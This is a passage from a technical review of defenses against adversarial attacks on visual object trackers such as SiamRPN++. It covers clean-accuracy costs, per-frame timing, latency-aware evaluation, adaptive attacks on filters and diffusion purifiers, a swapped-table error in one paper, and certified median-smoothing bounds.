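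Few cameras are under attack 10% of the time, so average precision alone would not justify running any of these defenses continuously. The case for them depends on how much a lost target matters. A security camera that loses an intruder for one minute has failed, whereas slightly looser bounding boxes during the rest of the month may do no harm.

Small differences in the table mean little. Between JPEG qualities 96 and 90, clean precision rose and fell by about half a point from one setting to the next, which is probably noise. Most of the accuracy drop from resizing occurs at the mildest setting. Shrinking the frame by a tenth lowers accuracy by 4.9 points, and shrinking it to half size lowers it by only another 1.2, so lost detail can't be the whole explanation.

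The loss in clean precision also depends on the dataset and the tracker. With ResNet-50, LRR lost only 0.1 points on LaSOT and 0.2 on UAV123, but 3.9 on NFS30. With MobileNetV2, its effect ranged from a gain of 0.3 points on TrackingNet to a loss of 2.3 on NFS240. On UAV123, DISCO reduced the ResNet-50 tracker's precision by 0.4 points and the MobileNetV2 tracker's by 5.7. The run-time defense consistently caused large losses, including 14.3 points on UAV123 and 13.3 on NFS30.

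### Filtering one input or both

Wu and colleagues tested AADN on clean video with its filter on the template, on the search region and on both.

| Input filtered | OTB100 success | OTB100 precision (%) | LaSOT success | VOT2018 EAO | VOT2018 robustness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.695 | 90.5 | 0.496 | 0.352 | 0.29 |
| Template | 0.672 | 88.4 | 0.501 | 0.343 | 0.30 |
| Search region | 0.640 | 84.7 | 0.432 | 0.245 | 0.51 |
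| Both | 0.644 | 85.0 | 0.455 | 0.248 | 0.51 |

Filtering the template reduces clean accuracy only slightly. Filtering the search region lowers precision on OTB100 by 5.8 points, about as much as DISCO does, and lowers EAO on VOT2018 by 30%. Box accuracy on VOT2018 fell only from 0.601 to 0.581, so nearly all of the EAO loss comes from losing the target more often. Based on the ratio between the robustness scores and lost-target counts that Xu and colleagues report, filtering the search region raised the number of lost targets from about 62 to 109.

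Oddly, filtering both the template and the search region lowers clean accuracy slightly less than filtering only the search region. Wu and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the mismatch between a filtered search region and an unfiltered template.

A rough estimate of the mismatch penalty assumes that each filter has its own effect on the score and that filtering only one input lowers the score by a further fixed amount, m. On LaSOT, the score fell by 0.064 with only the search-region filter and rose by 0.005 with only the template filter. Together these make a drop of 0.059, which includes m twice. With both filters there is no mismatch, and the score fell by 0.041, so 2m is 0.018 and m is 0.009. The same calculation gives an m of about 0.014 on OTB100 and 0.006 on VOT2018. Mismatch would then account for 14% of the drop from the search-region filter alone on LaSOT, 25% on OTB100 and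 6% on VOT2018.

The explanation may therefore be right, but most of the loss comes from the filter's effect on the search region itself. The training method is also evidence against the explanation. Wu and colleagues trained the search-region filter with clean templates, so it learned to produce images that match an unfiltered template.

### Can a defense improve tracking on clean video?

Jia and colleagues claimed in 2020 that their run-time defense improves tracking even without an attack. On clean OTB100 video, it raised DaSiamRPN's score from 0.880 to 0.886 and RT-MDNet's from 0.876 to 0.883. They call these success scores, but both trackers' success on clean video is about 0.65, so the numbers are almost certainly precision. They attribute the gains to the defense removing small perturbations added by cameras and image processing.

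Their VOT results on clean video are less favorable:

| Tracker | Benchmark | EAO, without → with defense | Robustness, without → with defense (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DaSiamRPN | VOT2018 | 0.380 → 0.384 | 0.272 → 0.253 |
| DaSiamRPN | VOT2016 | 0.439 → 0.418 | 0.224 → 0.214 |
| RT-MDNet | VOT2018 | 0.176 → 0.179 | 0.567 → 0.538 |
| RT-MDNet | VOT2016 | 0.370 → 0.374 | 0.196 → 0.168 |

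Both trackers lost the target less often with the defense on. EAO rose by 0.003 or 0.004 in three cases and fell by 0.021 in the fourth. The defense draws its false labels at random, so its scores probably vary from run to run. Jia and colleagues report no repeated runs, so gains this small could be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues later measured a loss of 19.4 points on clean OTB100 video, about thirty times the claimed gain. They used a different tracker, SiamRPN++, and perhaps settings that did not suit it, so their result does not prove the 2020 figures wrong. But someone who adds the defense to a new tracker has more reason to expect a large loss than a small gain.

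Xu and colleagues report no clean scores for DiffDf, though they say its losses preserve performance on clean images. Its scores under attack give a rough limit on how much it lowers clean performance, because an attack should not help the tracker. When CSA attacked both inputs, the defended tracker scored below the undefended tracker's clean results, by 0.041 in success on OTB100, 0.030 in success on LaSOT and 0.069 in EAO on VOT2018. DiffDf probably lowers clean scores by no more than that, but the limit isn't strict, since LRR scored higher under CSA than on clean OTB100 video.

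### Time per frame

Three groups timed defenses in front of SiamRPN++. The last column assumes that one machine runs the defense and then the tracker.

| Defense | Added time (ms) | Tracker alone (ms) | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| AADN, template only | 0.27 | 9.35 | 104 |
| AADN, search region only | 4.94 | 9.35 | 70 |
| AADN, both | 5.36 | 9.35 | 68 |
| DiffDf, search region | 3.9 | 16.5 | 49 |
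| LRR without resampling | 35 | 16 | 20 |
| LRR | 39 | 16 | 18 |
| DiffPure, 1 step | 146 | 16 | 6 |
| Run-time defense (2020) | 215 | 16 | 4 |
| DiffPure, 10 steps | 742 | 16 | 1.3 |
| DiffPure, 50 steps | 3,391 | 16 | 0.3 |

A fine-tuned tracker adds no time. Resizing or compressing so small a crop should take a millisecond or two at most.

Wu and colleagues trained AADN on an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card, and Xu and colleagues trained DiffDf on an RTX 3090 Ti. Each group presumably timed the defenses on the card it used for training, so it is fairer to compare the time each defense adds relative to the tracker's own running time. AADN on both inputs adds a little over half the tracker's running time, LRR adds about 2.5 times the tracker's running time, and the run-time defense adds 13 times.

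It is unclear how long DiffPure takes at its default of 100 steps. At about 66 milliseconds per extra step, 100 steps would take almost 7 seconds, but Chen and colleagues also report 26 seconds for one 256-by-256-pixel image. They may have used different settings or hardware.

Xu and colleagues report 34.0 frames per second for the tracker with DiffDf, but that includes the time spent generating the attack. Without the attack, the two together should reach about 49. DiffDf's own speed is also hard to reconcile with its size. In their table, CSA's generator adds 33 billion arithmetic operations per frame and takes 9.1 milliseconds, while DiffDf adds 248 billion and takes only 3.9. DiffDf would therefore have to run at about 64 trillion operations per second, but an RTX 3090 Ti peaks at around 40 trillion in 32-bit arithmetic. Lower-precision arithmetic could explain the gap, or the timing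 may have left out part of the work.

### Keeping up with 30 frames per second

On a desktop graphics card, AADN and DiffDf fit within the 33 milliseconds available per frame at 30 frames per second. LRR doesn't, because cleaning takes 39 milliseconds and tracking takes 16, a total of 55 milliseconds per frame, or 18 frames per second.

Chen and colleagues report about 25 frames per second for LRR and 29 for LRR without resampling, assuming that the attacker and defender use separate machines. These rates count only the cleaning time (39 ms per frame for LRR), not the tracker's. Giving the tracker its own processor would not necessarily make these rates achievable. The program cuts each search region around the previous frame's box, so if LRR cleans the search region, it can't start on the next frame until the tracker has finished the current one. Cleaning whole frames would remove this dependence,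 but a 1280 by 720 frame has fourteen times as many pixels as a search region.

The LRR paper also argues that the time LRR adds is negligible against slow attacks such as RTAA, because the attacked frames arrive at less than 0.1 frames per second. But it also reports that RTAA takes 215 milliseconds per frame, which is almost 5 frames per second. An attacker that slow could not disturb live video anyway, and the defender still has to clean every ordinary frame at full speed.

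To save time, they propose comparing the target's overlap with the previous frame and skipping the cleaning when it is high. This would skip 25% of frames while keeping the overlap at 85% or more. The saving depends on which boxes the program compares:

- If it compares the last two finished boxes, it can decide before processing the new frame. The average time falls from 55 to 45 milliseconds, or 22 frames per second.
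- If it needs a box for the new frame, it has to track the uncleaned frame first, and then clean it and track it again in three cases out of four. The average is 16 + 0.75 · 55, or about 57 milliseconds, slightly slower than cleaning every frame.

Even in the better case, three quarters of the frames still take 55 milliseconds.

### How a late box becomes a wrong one

All the scores so far come from benchmarks that give the tracker as long as it needs on each frame, then compare its box with the true one for that same frame. A real camera keeps producing frames while the tracker works. *PVT++* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes two resulting problems. The box is out of date by the time it is ready, and a tracker slower than the camera skips frames, so the target moves further between the frames the tracker does process.

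Latency-aware evaluation measures how a tracker's delay affects its accuracy by comparing the true box at each moment with the newest box the tracker has finished by then. *Towards Streaming Perception* (2020) applies this idea to object detection and describes an earlier real-time challenge in the VOT2017 tracking competition, which reused a tracker's last output until the next one was ready. *Predictive Visual Tracking* (2021) introduces a latency-aware benchmark for trackers and notes that even a tracker that runs faster than the camera's frame rate outputs its boxes late.

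The next table applies the method to LRR at 55 milliseconds per frame. It assumes a target 100 pixels wide that moves 10 pixels per frame and a tracker that makes no other errors. The program starts on frame 0 and always takes the newest frame next, so it processes frames 0, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8 and skips 2, 5 and 7.

| Frame arriving | Time (ms) | Newest finished box | Error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
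| 4 | 133 | frame 1 | 30 |
| 5 | 167 | frame 3 | 20 |
| 6 | 200 | frame 3 | 30 |
| 7 | 233 | frame 4 | 30 |
| 8 | 267 | frame 4 | 40 |
| 9 | 300 | frame 6 | 30 |

Five of the six boxes exceed the 20-pixel error limit for precision, although the tracker found the target correctly in every frame it processed. A 30-pixel error gives an overlap of 0.54 with the true box. Without LRR, the tracker takes 16 milliseconds per frame and is always one frame behind, which gives an error of 10 pixels and an overlap of 0.82.

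The run-time defense takes about 231 milliseconds per frame, including tracking, so it would process only every seventh frame, and its boxes would be about eleven frames old on average. By then, the target in this example would have moved completely off the box. Skipping frames would also make the defense's own labels wrong, because they fail once a target this wide has moved more than 25 pixels since the last predicted box. A target moving 4 pixels per frame would move 28 pixels in seven frames.

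This evaluation counts any tracker faster than the camera as exactly one frame late, so it doesn't distinguish a fast defense from a slightly slower one. Li and colleagues therefore allow a delay σ of between zero and one frame. At 30 frames per second, SiamRPN++ alone takes 0.28 of a frame in AADN's timings, and 0.44 with both filters running. At σ = 0.35, the tracker would be on time alone but a frame late with the filters.

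Li and colleagues also train a small network to predict where the target will be when the tracker finishes processing a frame. On a robotic platform, SiamRPN++ with MobileNet ran at about 22 frames per second, too slow to keep up with the camera even without a defense. Their simplest predictor, which uses only past motion, raised the tracker's latency-aware success on one drone benchmark from 0.305 to 0.385. Prediction could also compensate for part of a defense's delay. But it extrapolates from past boxes, so an attacker who has already moved those boxes would also move the prediction.

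Nobody appears to have published latency-aware scores for a defended tracker. For AADN, the ordinary scores are probably close to those it would get with a live camera on a desktop machine. For LRR and slower defenses, the ordinary scores overstate accuracy whenever the target moves quickly.

### Training costs

Only Xu and colleagues report a training time, which is 13 hours for DiffDf. The DiffDf network has about 114 million parameters, compared with 33 million for SiamRPN++ and 1.6 million for DISCO.

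LRR needs much more preparation. Each of its 490,000 training examples has five frames to perturb, which makes 2.45 million gradient steps. Chen and colleagues timed RTAA at about 21.5 milliseconds per step. At that speed, generating the examples one frame at a time would take about 15 hours before LRR's training began, though batching would shorten this.

Fine-tuning and probably AADN require training for every new tracker, whereas a trained DISCO, DiffDf or LRR network is easier to reuse across trackers. The run-time defense needs no training.

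## How the defenses fared against adaptive attacks

Most scores for filters and purifiers come from non-adaptive attacks, which ignore the cleaning step. Adaptive attacks are a realistic threat because researchers often publish their defense code, so an attacker can practice on a copy.

In Wu and colleagues' detailed adaptive tests, their trained filter, AADN, lost most of its benefit when the attack covered the search region. The case for adaptive testing comes from research on image classifiers, where many defenses looked strong until researchers designed attacks specifically to defeat them.

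### Defenses that only hid the gradient

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) bypassed ten methods for detecting attacked images. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a machine learning conference. Seven relied on hiding the gradient that attackers follow to find a harmful perturbation, which stopped the standard attacks but left the classifier almost as vulnerable as before. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other one partly.

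JPEG compression can unintentionally hide the gradient from an attack. With a rounding step of 20, pattern weights of 27 and 28 both become 20. A tiny change to the image therefore has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. A larger change can still alter the output, since adding 4 to a weight of 27 gives 31, which rounds to 40.

An attacker can get around a compression defense by running the real compression when testing a perturbation, but computing the gradient as if compression changed nothing. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It works when a cleaning step's output resembles its input, as it is meant to.

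An attacker needs no special technique to get around resizing. Shrinking by half cancels the pattern 130, 110, 130, 110, as in the earlier example, but an attacker who expects the shrinking can use 130, 130, 110, 110 instead. Each pair keeps its value, so the pattern survives within the same perturbation budget. Shrinking a search region to a scale of 0.3 leaves about 17,600 of its 195,075 values, which gives the attacker fewer patterns to choose from, but still a great many. The high scores for resizing in Chen and colleagues' tests are therefore likely to fall against an attacker who expects it.

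In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more classifier defenses, although the researchers who proposed them had tried to test them adaptively. No single attack worked on all of them. Running a standard attack on the defended model is therefore only a first test, and if it fails, the attack may have been too weak to show whether the defense works.

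Athalye and colleagues list some signs that the attack is at fault. One is that a single large step does more harm than many small ones, and another is that an attacker without full access to the model does more harm than one with it. Random noise may also do at least as much harm as computed perturbations. Finally, the attack may sometimes fail even with an unlimited perturbation budget, which would let the attacker paint over the target.

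The tests of SFPT, the text-guided defense for color and thermal video, fail two of these checks. In Wang and colleagues' results on LasHeR, FGSM harmed the undefended tracker less than both Gaussian noise and the black-box IoU Attack did, so withstanding this FGSM attack is weak evidence of robustness.

### What an adaptive test of a tracker involves

An attack on a defended tracker has to run alongside it. If researchers instead replay perturbations recorded against the undefended tracker, the perturbations can land on the wrong part of the scene and make the defense look better than it is. For example, by the sixth frame, the search region in the undefended run may have drifted 160 pixels to the right, while the defended tracker's search region is still centered on the target.

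An adaptive attack on a retrained tracker is a white-box attack on its new weights. The tester should try several losses, because raising the summed loss of the tracker's two branches doesn't always move the predicted box. An attack that uses a trained generator, such as CSA, needs a new generator trained against those weights.

For a filter such as AADN, the attacker has to compute the gradient through the filter and the tracker together. This is easy, since AADN's own training already does it. RTAA takes 215 milliseconds per frame on SiamRPN++ alone and would take perhaps 340 with both filters included, so a run through the 110,000 frames of UAV123 would take only about ten hours on one graphics card.

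A randomized purifier such as DiffPure adds fresh noise every time it runs, so a gradient from one run may be useless against the next. The attacker can average the gradient over many runs, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Averaging 20 independent runs cuts the random part of the gradient by a factor of √20, or about 4.5.

LRR rebuilds each frame from five consecutive ones, so each perturbed frame can affect up to five reconstructions. A strong attack would choose the perturbation in frame t to harm the tracker in frames t to t + 4. An attack optimized only for the current frame would be weaker but still worth running, and it would take roughly a day on UAV123 at the speeds Chen and colleagues report.

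Jia and colleagues' run-time defense can start to harm tracking once the predicted box has drifted, so an attacker could concentrate on the first few frames of the video.

### AADN against attacks retrained to beat it

Wu and colleagues joined AADN and SiamRPN++ into one network, retrained the CSA and DFA generators to fool it, and also ran IoU Attack on it. The table shows results for the two retrained generators. Each cell gives the score under the adaptive attack, then the recovered shares under the non-adaptive and adaptive attacks.

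| Attack | Input attacked and filtered | OTB100 success | VOT2018 EAO | LaSOT success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSA | Template | 0.650 (82% → 73%) | 0.241 (68% → 52%) | 0.471 (93% → 76%) |
| CSA | Search region | 0.461 (61% → 32%) | 0.104 (30% → 12%) | 0.261 (57% → 26%) |
| CSA | Both | 0.403 (63% → 21%) | 0.109 (24% → 13%) | 0.221 (52% → 16%) |
| DFA | Template | 0.606 (64% → 61%) | 0.268 (70% → 61%) | 0.444 (85% → 59%) |
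| DFA | Search region | 0.486 (62% → 42%) | 0.122 (35% → 18%) | 0.256 (53% → 28%) |
| DFA | Both | 0.424 (59% → 20%) | 0.111 (22% → 15%) | 0.234 (57% → 20%) |

When CSA attacks both of the tracker's inputs on OTB100, AADN recovers 63% of the success score lost to the attack if the attacker ignores the defense. It recovers only 21% if the attacker retrains CSA against AADN.

The template filter held up much better, recovering at least half of the lost performance on all three benchmarks under the adaptive attacks. One likely reason is that a generator for template attacks is hard to train. In Yan and colleagues' tests, adding the loss that shrinks the predicted box even weakened the attack on the template, because the generator's training goals were hard to balance. Retraining a generator for an adaptive attack is probably difficult for the same reason.

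The filter kept between a third and two thirds of its original benefit on the search region, which matters more in practice. On OTB100 and LaSOT, it kept even less when the attack covered both inputs. The retrained attack may have learned to exploit the two filters together.

AADN still did better than no defense in all 18 comparisons in the table, and Wu and colleagues conclude that it "maintains effective defense" against adaptive CSA on OTB100 and LaSOT. But AADN lowers success on clean video, so its overall benefit depends on how often attacks occur. With both filters on and an attacker who ignores them, AADN raises average success on OTB100 only if CSA attacks both inputs in more than 18% of the video. If the attacker retrains, the threshold is 39%. On LaSOT, the corresponding thresholds are 20% and 44%.

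These results probably still overstate AADN's robustness, because the tests leave out RTAA and SPARK, which optimize their perturbations during tracking. The strength of a retrained generator also depends on its training settings, and Wu and colleagues don't describe tuning them.

CSA has no fixed limit on perturbation size. Its training loss weights perturbation size at 500, shrinking the box at 1 and lowering the target's scores at 0.1, and Yan and colleagues note that changing these weights makes the attack stronger or harder to see. Wu and colleagues report neither the weights they used for retraining nor the size of the new perturbations. If the perturbations grew, part of AADN's decline comes from their size rather than from the attack's adaptation to the defense. If they shrank, an attacker who kept to the original size could do more damage.

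### Why the adaptive IoU Attack did less harm

IoU Attack, by contrast, did less harm when the attacker queried the filtered tracker than when the attacker ignored the filter. Wu and colleagues' clean scores for the same search-region filter help explain this.

| Condition, with the search-region filter on | OTB100 success | VOT2018 EAO | LaSOT success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.640 | 0.245 | 0.432 |
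| Non-adaptive IoU Attack | 0.618 | 0.265 | 0.386 |
| Adaptive IoU Attack | 0.627 | 0.334 | 0.432 |

On LaSOT, the filtered tracker did exactly as well under the adaptive attack as on clean video, and on OTB100 it lost only 0.013. This doesn't make AADN secure against IoU Attack, because an attacker who knows about the filter can still use the non-adaptive perturbation, which did more harm. The fair figures for AADN are the lower ones from the non-adaptive attack, which correspond to recovered shares of 61% on OTB100 and 32% on LaSOT.

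Wu and colleagues attribute the result to how IoU Attack handles difficult frames. They say it optimizes new noise only on frames where the overlap score is below a threshold, and otherwise reuses the noise from earlier frames. Because the tracker's boxes stay accurate with AADN in place, they argue, the attack keeps reusing noise that has already failed. Chen and colleagues instead describe the attack as adding noise until the overlap falls below the threshold.

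In either version, the attack probably got stuck because the filter removed every noise pattern it tried, so the search had nothing to improve on. The published test shows only that the unmodified attack fails. An attacker who knew about the filter would change the search, for example by starting from coarse patterns that a filter is less likely to remove, or by allowing more queries.

The VOT2018 result is stranger because the filtered tracker's EAO was 36% higher under the adaptive attack (0.334) than on clean video (0.245), when an attack should lower it. Its box accuracy under attack (0.647) was even higher than the unfiltered tracker's on clean video (0.601). The increase in EAO looks too large to be chance, and reused noise doesn't explain it. A difference in settings between the two tests is a more likely cause.

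### Swapped figures for VOT2018

According to Wu and colleagues, AADN made the tracker lose its target more often when the adaptive CSA attacked the search region on VOT2018. The robustness score (lower is better) rose from 1.147 without the filter to 1.573 with it. They interpret this as a trade-off in which the filter makes the boxes more accurate but the tracker loses more targets.

The 1.147 is almost certainly in the wrong row. Three papers report what CSA does to the undefended SiamRPN++ on VOT2018:

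| Paper | Template attacked: accuracy, robustness | Search region attacked: accuracy, robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 0.541, 1.147 | 0.486, 2.074 |
| Xu and colleagues | 0.541, 1.147 | 0.508, 1.456 |
| Wu and colleagues | 0.485, 2.145 | 0.541, 1.147 |

Wu and colleagues' table swaps the template and search-region figures for CSA, except for the EAO scores. Its search-region figures match the template figures in the other two papers to three decimal places, while the EAO for the template attack is 0.123 in all three papers. As printed, the table would mean that the tracker lost its target nearly twice as often under the template attack as under the search-region attack and still had the better EAO. The DFA figures are in the expected order.

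With the rows corrected, the trade-off disappears. AADN lowers the robustness score under the adaptive attack on the search region by 27%, from 2.145 to 1.573, which is still three times the 0.51 that the filtered tracker scores on clean video. After the correction, the template filter lowers its robustness score under adaptive attack by 54%, rather than the 76% in the paper.

### Which other defenses faced an adaptive attack

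Chen and colleagues describe no attack computed through LRR. LRR did well against attacks that were not in its training, but this doesn't show that it can withstand an attacker who knows about it. The text label doesn't prevent a gradient attack, because the attacker can keep it fixed while perturbing the search regions.

Xu and colleagues describe no adaptive test of DiffDf. Their list of limitations covers computing cost, the lack of joint training with the tracker, and image types such as infrared, but not an attacker who knows about the defense. The obvious next experiment is to retrain the CSA generator with DiffDf in the loop, as was done for AADN. AADN's results give reason to expect that DiffDf would score lower in this test, but not by how much, because the two networks have different designs and training goals.

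In their 2026 paper on feature regularization, Wu and other members of the AADN group say that existing defenses perform poorly against adaptive attacks. They claim that their own retrained tracker does better, but the abstract gives no scores to support this. Retraining has an advantage against adaptive attacks because it leaves no separate cleaning step for the attacker to get around.

Wang and colleagues don't say whether they computed their attacks on SFPT through its added modules, so it is unclear whether any of them were adaptive. PGD did heavy damage, but a non-adaptive attack could have done the same, because SFPT keeps most of the base tracker's weights and a perturbation made for that tracker could also work on SFPT. An adaptive PGD test would take little extra work, since the training procedure already computes a gradient through the defense.

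Alarm systems have faced tougher tests, notably the *FlyTrap* experiments, in which attacks designed to evade PercepGuard and VOGUES sharply lowered their alarm rates.

### What tests of diffusion purifiers for images found

Researchers have tested diffusion purifiers for classifiers against adaptive attacks several times. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2025) found errors in how earlier tests computed the gradient through the denoising steps. With these errors fixed, adaptive attacks sharply reduced the protection. Purifiers kept some robustness when the classifier voted over several purified copies of each image, but perturbations spread more systematically over the image defeated that as well.

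Researchers who propose new purifiers are more optimistic. *Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) presents a purifier that adds strong noise to the regions the classifier relies on most and weak noise elsewhere. The researchers report that it outperforms most adversarial training and purification methods, and they tested it with their own adaptive attacks. Independent attackers have often done better than a defense's designers, so this is weaker evidence than a failed attack by someone else.

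A serious test takes a lot of computation and memory. Pei and colleagues ran PGD for 200 steps per image and averaged the gradient over 20 random runs at each step, or 4,000 gradients per image. For ImageNet, which has larger images, they used 20 steps, or 400 gradients. They tested on 512 images and repeated everything three times. Computing each gradient also requires keeping the intermediate results of every denoising step in memory, so they redesigned part of their purifier so the attack would fit on a 24-gigabyte graphics card.

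The same test would be much slower for a tracker. One step of DiffPure takes 146 milliseconds and the tracker takes another 16. At 400 gradients per frame, the forward passes alone would take 65 seconds per frame, or almost 11 hours for a 600-frame video. The attack also can't process a video's frames in parallel, because each crop depends on the box from the previous frame. This may be partly why Chen and colleagues tested DiffPure only against the standard attacks. DiffDf adds less than 4 milliseconds per frame, so it would be much faster to attack.

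An attacker can still target a live camera, even though an attack that takes a minute per frame is too slow for live video. The attacker can train a generator for days in advance, with the purifier included in the training, and then use it to attack each frame in milliseconds.

A purifier that works for classifiers could also do worse in front of a tracker, because a tracker can lose its target for good. In the earlier example, an attack moves the box 40 pixels per frame, and after seven successful pushes in a row the target lies entirely outside the search region. Suppose a randomized purifier stops each push with a probability of 70%, independently of the others, and the tracker recovers fully whenever a push fails. In a video of n frames, the chance that the attacker gets seven successes in a row at some point is about

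1 − exp(−n · (1 − p) · p⁷)

where p is the chance that a single push succeeds. With p = 0.3 and 1,000 frames, the tracker loses the target permanently in about 14% of videos. With p = 0.5, the figure is 98%. A classifier with the same purifier would be right 70% or 50% of the time, so the tracker is better off in the first case and much worse off in the second. Real trackers don't always recover fully after one good frame, which would make both figures worse.

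The classification results don't establish how much protection a purifier gives a tracker. Only an adaptive test on video can do that. Attacking a tracker could be harder than attacking a classifier, because the attacker has to move a box in a consistent direction over many frames, with fresh noise each time, instead of changing one label.

### Perturbations that the training did not cover

An adaptive attacker can also switch to another kind of perturbation. AADN was trained on weaker perturbations than RTAA uses, so a useful test would raise the attack budget step by step and plot the defended score at each level. The plot would show the budget at which the defense stops working. If the score did not fall to zero even at very large budgets, that would mean the attack was broken.

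Wang and colleagues tested SFPT with five kinds of random noise. On LasHeR, SFPT recovered 99% to 100% of the success lost to Gaussian and uniform noise, but only 63% of the loss from Rayleigh noise and 73% from exponential noise. Rayleigh and exponential noise take only positive values, so they brighten the whole image unless the researchers subtracted the average. That may be one reason SFPT handles them less well, since its training starts each perturbation from noise spread evenly around zero.

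Research on color trackers has a similar gap, since the AADN and DiffDf papers report no results under heavy random noise. Yan and colleagues found that heavy Gaussian noise and heavy impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, each lowered the success of the undefended SiamRPN++ on OTB100 to 0.389. CSA lowered it to 0.349 with far less visible changes. An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can therefore do nearly as much damage without using gradients.

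Blur is harder for a cleaning step to undo than an added pattern because it removes detail. *Learning to Adversarially Blur Visual Object Tracking* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) computes motion blur that looks natural but misleads trackers. Resizing a blurred frame would blur it further. DISCO and LRR learn to rebuild clean pixels from examples with added patterns, so their training does little to teach them to sharpen a blurred target. Earlier frames could help LRR if the attacker left some of them sharp.

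Printed patterns pose a more basic problem for purifiers. Yan and colleagues mention a poster, designed by other researchers, that misleads a simple tracker called GOTURN. A purifier tries to recover the frame as the camera recorded it, and the poster is part of that frame, so even a perfect purifier would leave it in. Protection against such objects has to come from the tracker or from a check on its output.

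### Who has repeated the tests

The scores for AADN, LRR and DiffDf come from the groups that built those defenses. In the clearest case of one group rerunning another's tracker defense, Chen and colleagues tested Jia and colleagues' run-time defense and found that it mostly made the tracker worse. One repeat proves little about the other defenses, but it shows how much results can depend on the tracker, the settings and who runs the test.

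The attacks reproduce better, at least on OTB100. Yan and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues all measured a success of 0.527 under CSA's template attack and between 0.346 and 0.349 under its search-region attack. On VOT2018, the search-region attack raised the robustness score to 2.074 in Yan and colleagues' tests but only to 1.456 in Xu and colleagues' tests, so part of the difference between two defenses on that benchmark may come from the attack.

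### Guarantees instead of tests

Even a careful adaptive test covers only the attacks that someone thought of. A certified bound is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within a given budget can change the output by more than a stated amount. AADN, LRR, DiffDf and SFPT have no such proof, only experimental results.

For tasks with numerical outputs, such as boxes, one method is median smoothing, which Chiang, Curry and colleagues (2020) applied to object detection in *Detection as Regression*. The program adds Gaussian noise of size σ to many copies of the image, runs the model on each and takes the median of the results. If the attacker's perturbation has an l2 norm of at most r, the median under attack must lie between two percentiles of the results on the clean image:

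Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With r/σ = 0.5, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If the predicted center lies between 497 and 505 pixels at those percentiles, no attack within the budget can push the median center outside that range.

The budgets that tracker attacks use are far too large for this to work directly. Changing every value in a search region by 10 gray levels gives an l2 norm of about 17.3 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. For r/σ to be 0.5, σ would have to be about 35 times the full range of pixel values, and no tracker could find anything in such noise. With a moderate σ of 0.1, the bound allows an l2 norm of 0.05, which is only about 0.03 gray levels when spread evenly over the search region. The bound would be more useful against an attacker who can change only a few pixels.

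Tracking adds a further difficulty because the attacker also influences where the next search region lies. A bound for frame 3 has to hold for every crop the attacker could have caused in frame 2. If the bound allows the center to be anywhere in a square of 11 by 11 pixels, there are 121 possible crops before counting changes in size. With 100 noisy copies of each, SiamRPN++ would need 12,100 runs, or about three minutes per frame without batching, and the set of possible crops could grow from frame to frame. Searching a fixed part of the image instead of following the last box would avoid this growth, but the tracker would have to search a much larger area in every frame.
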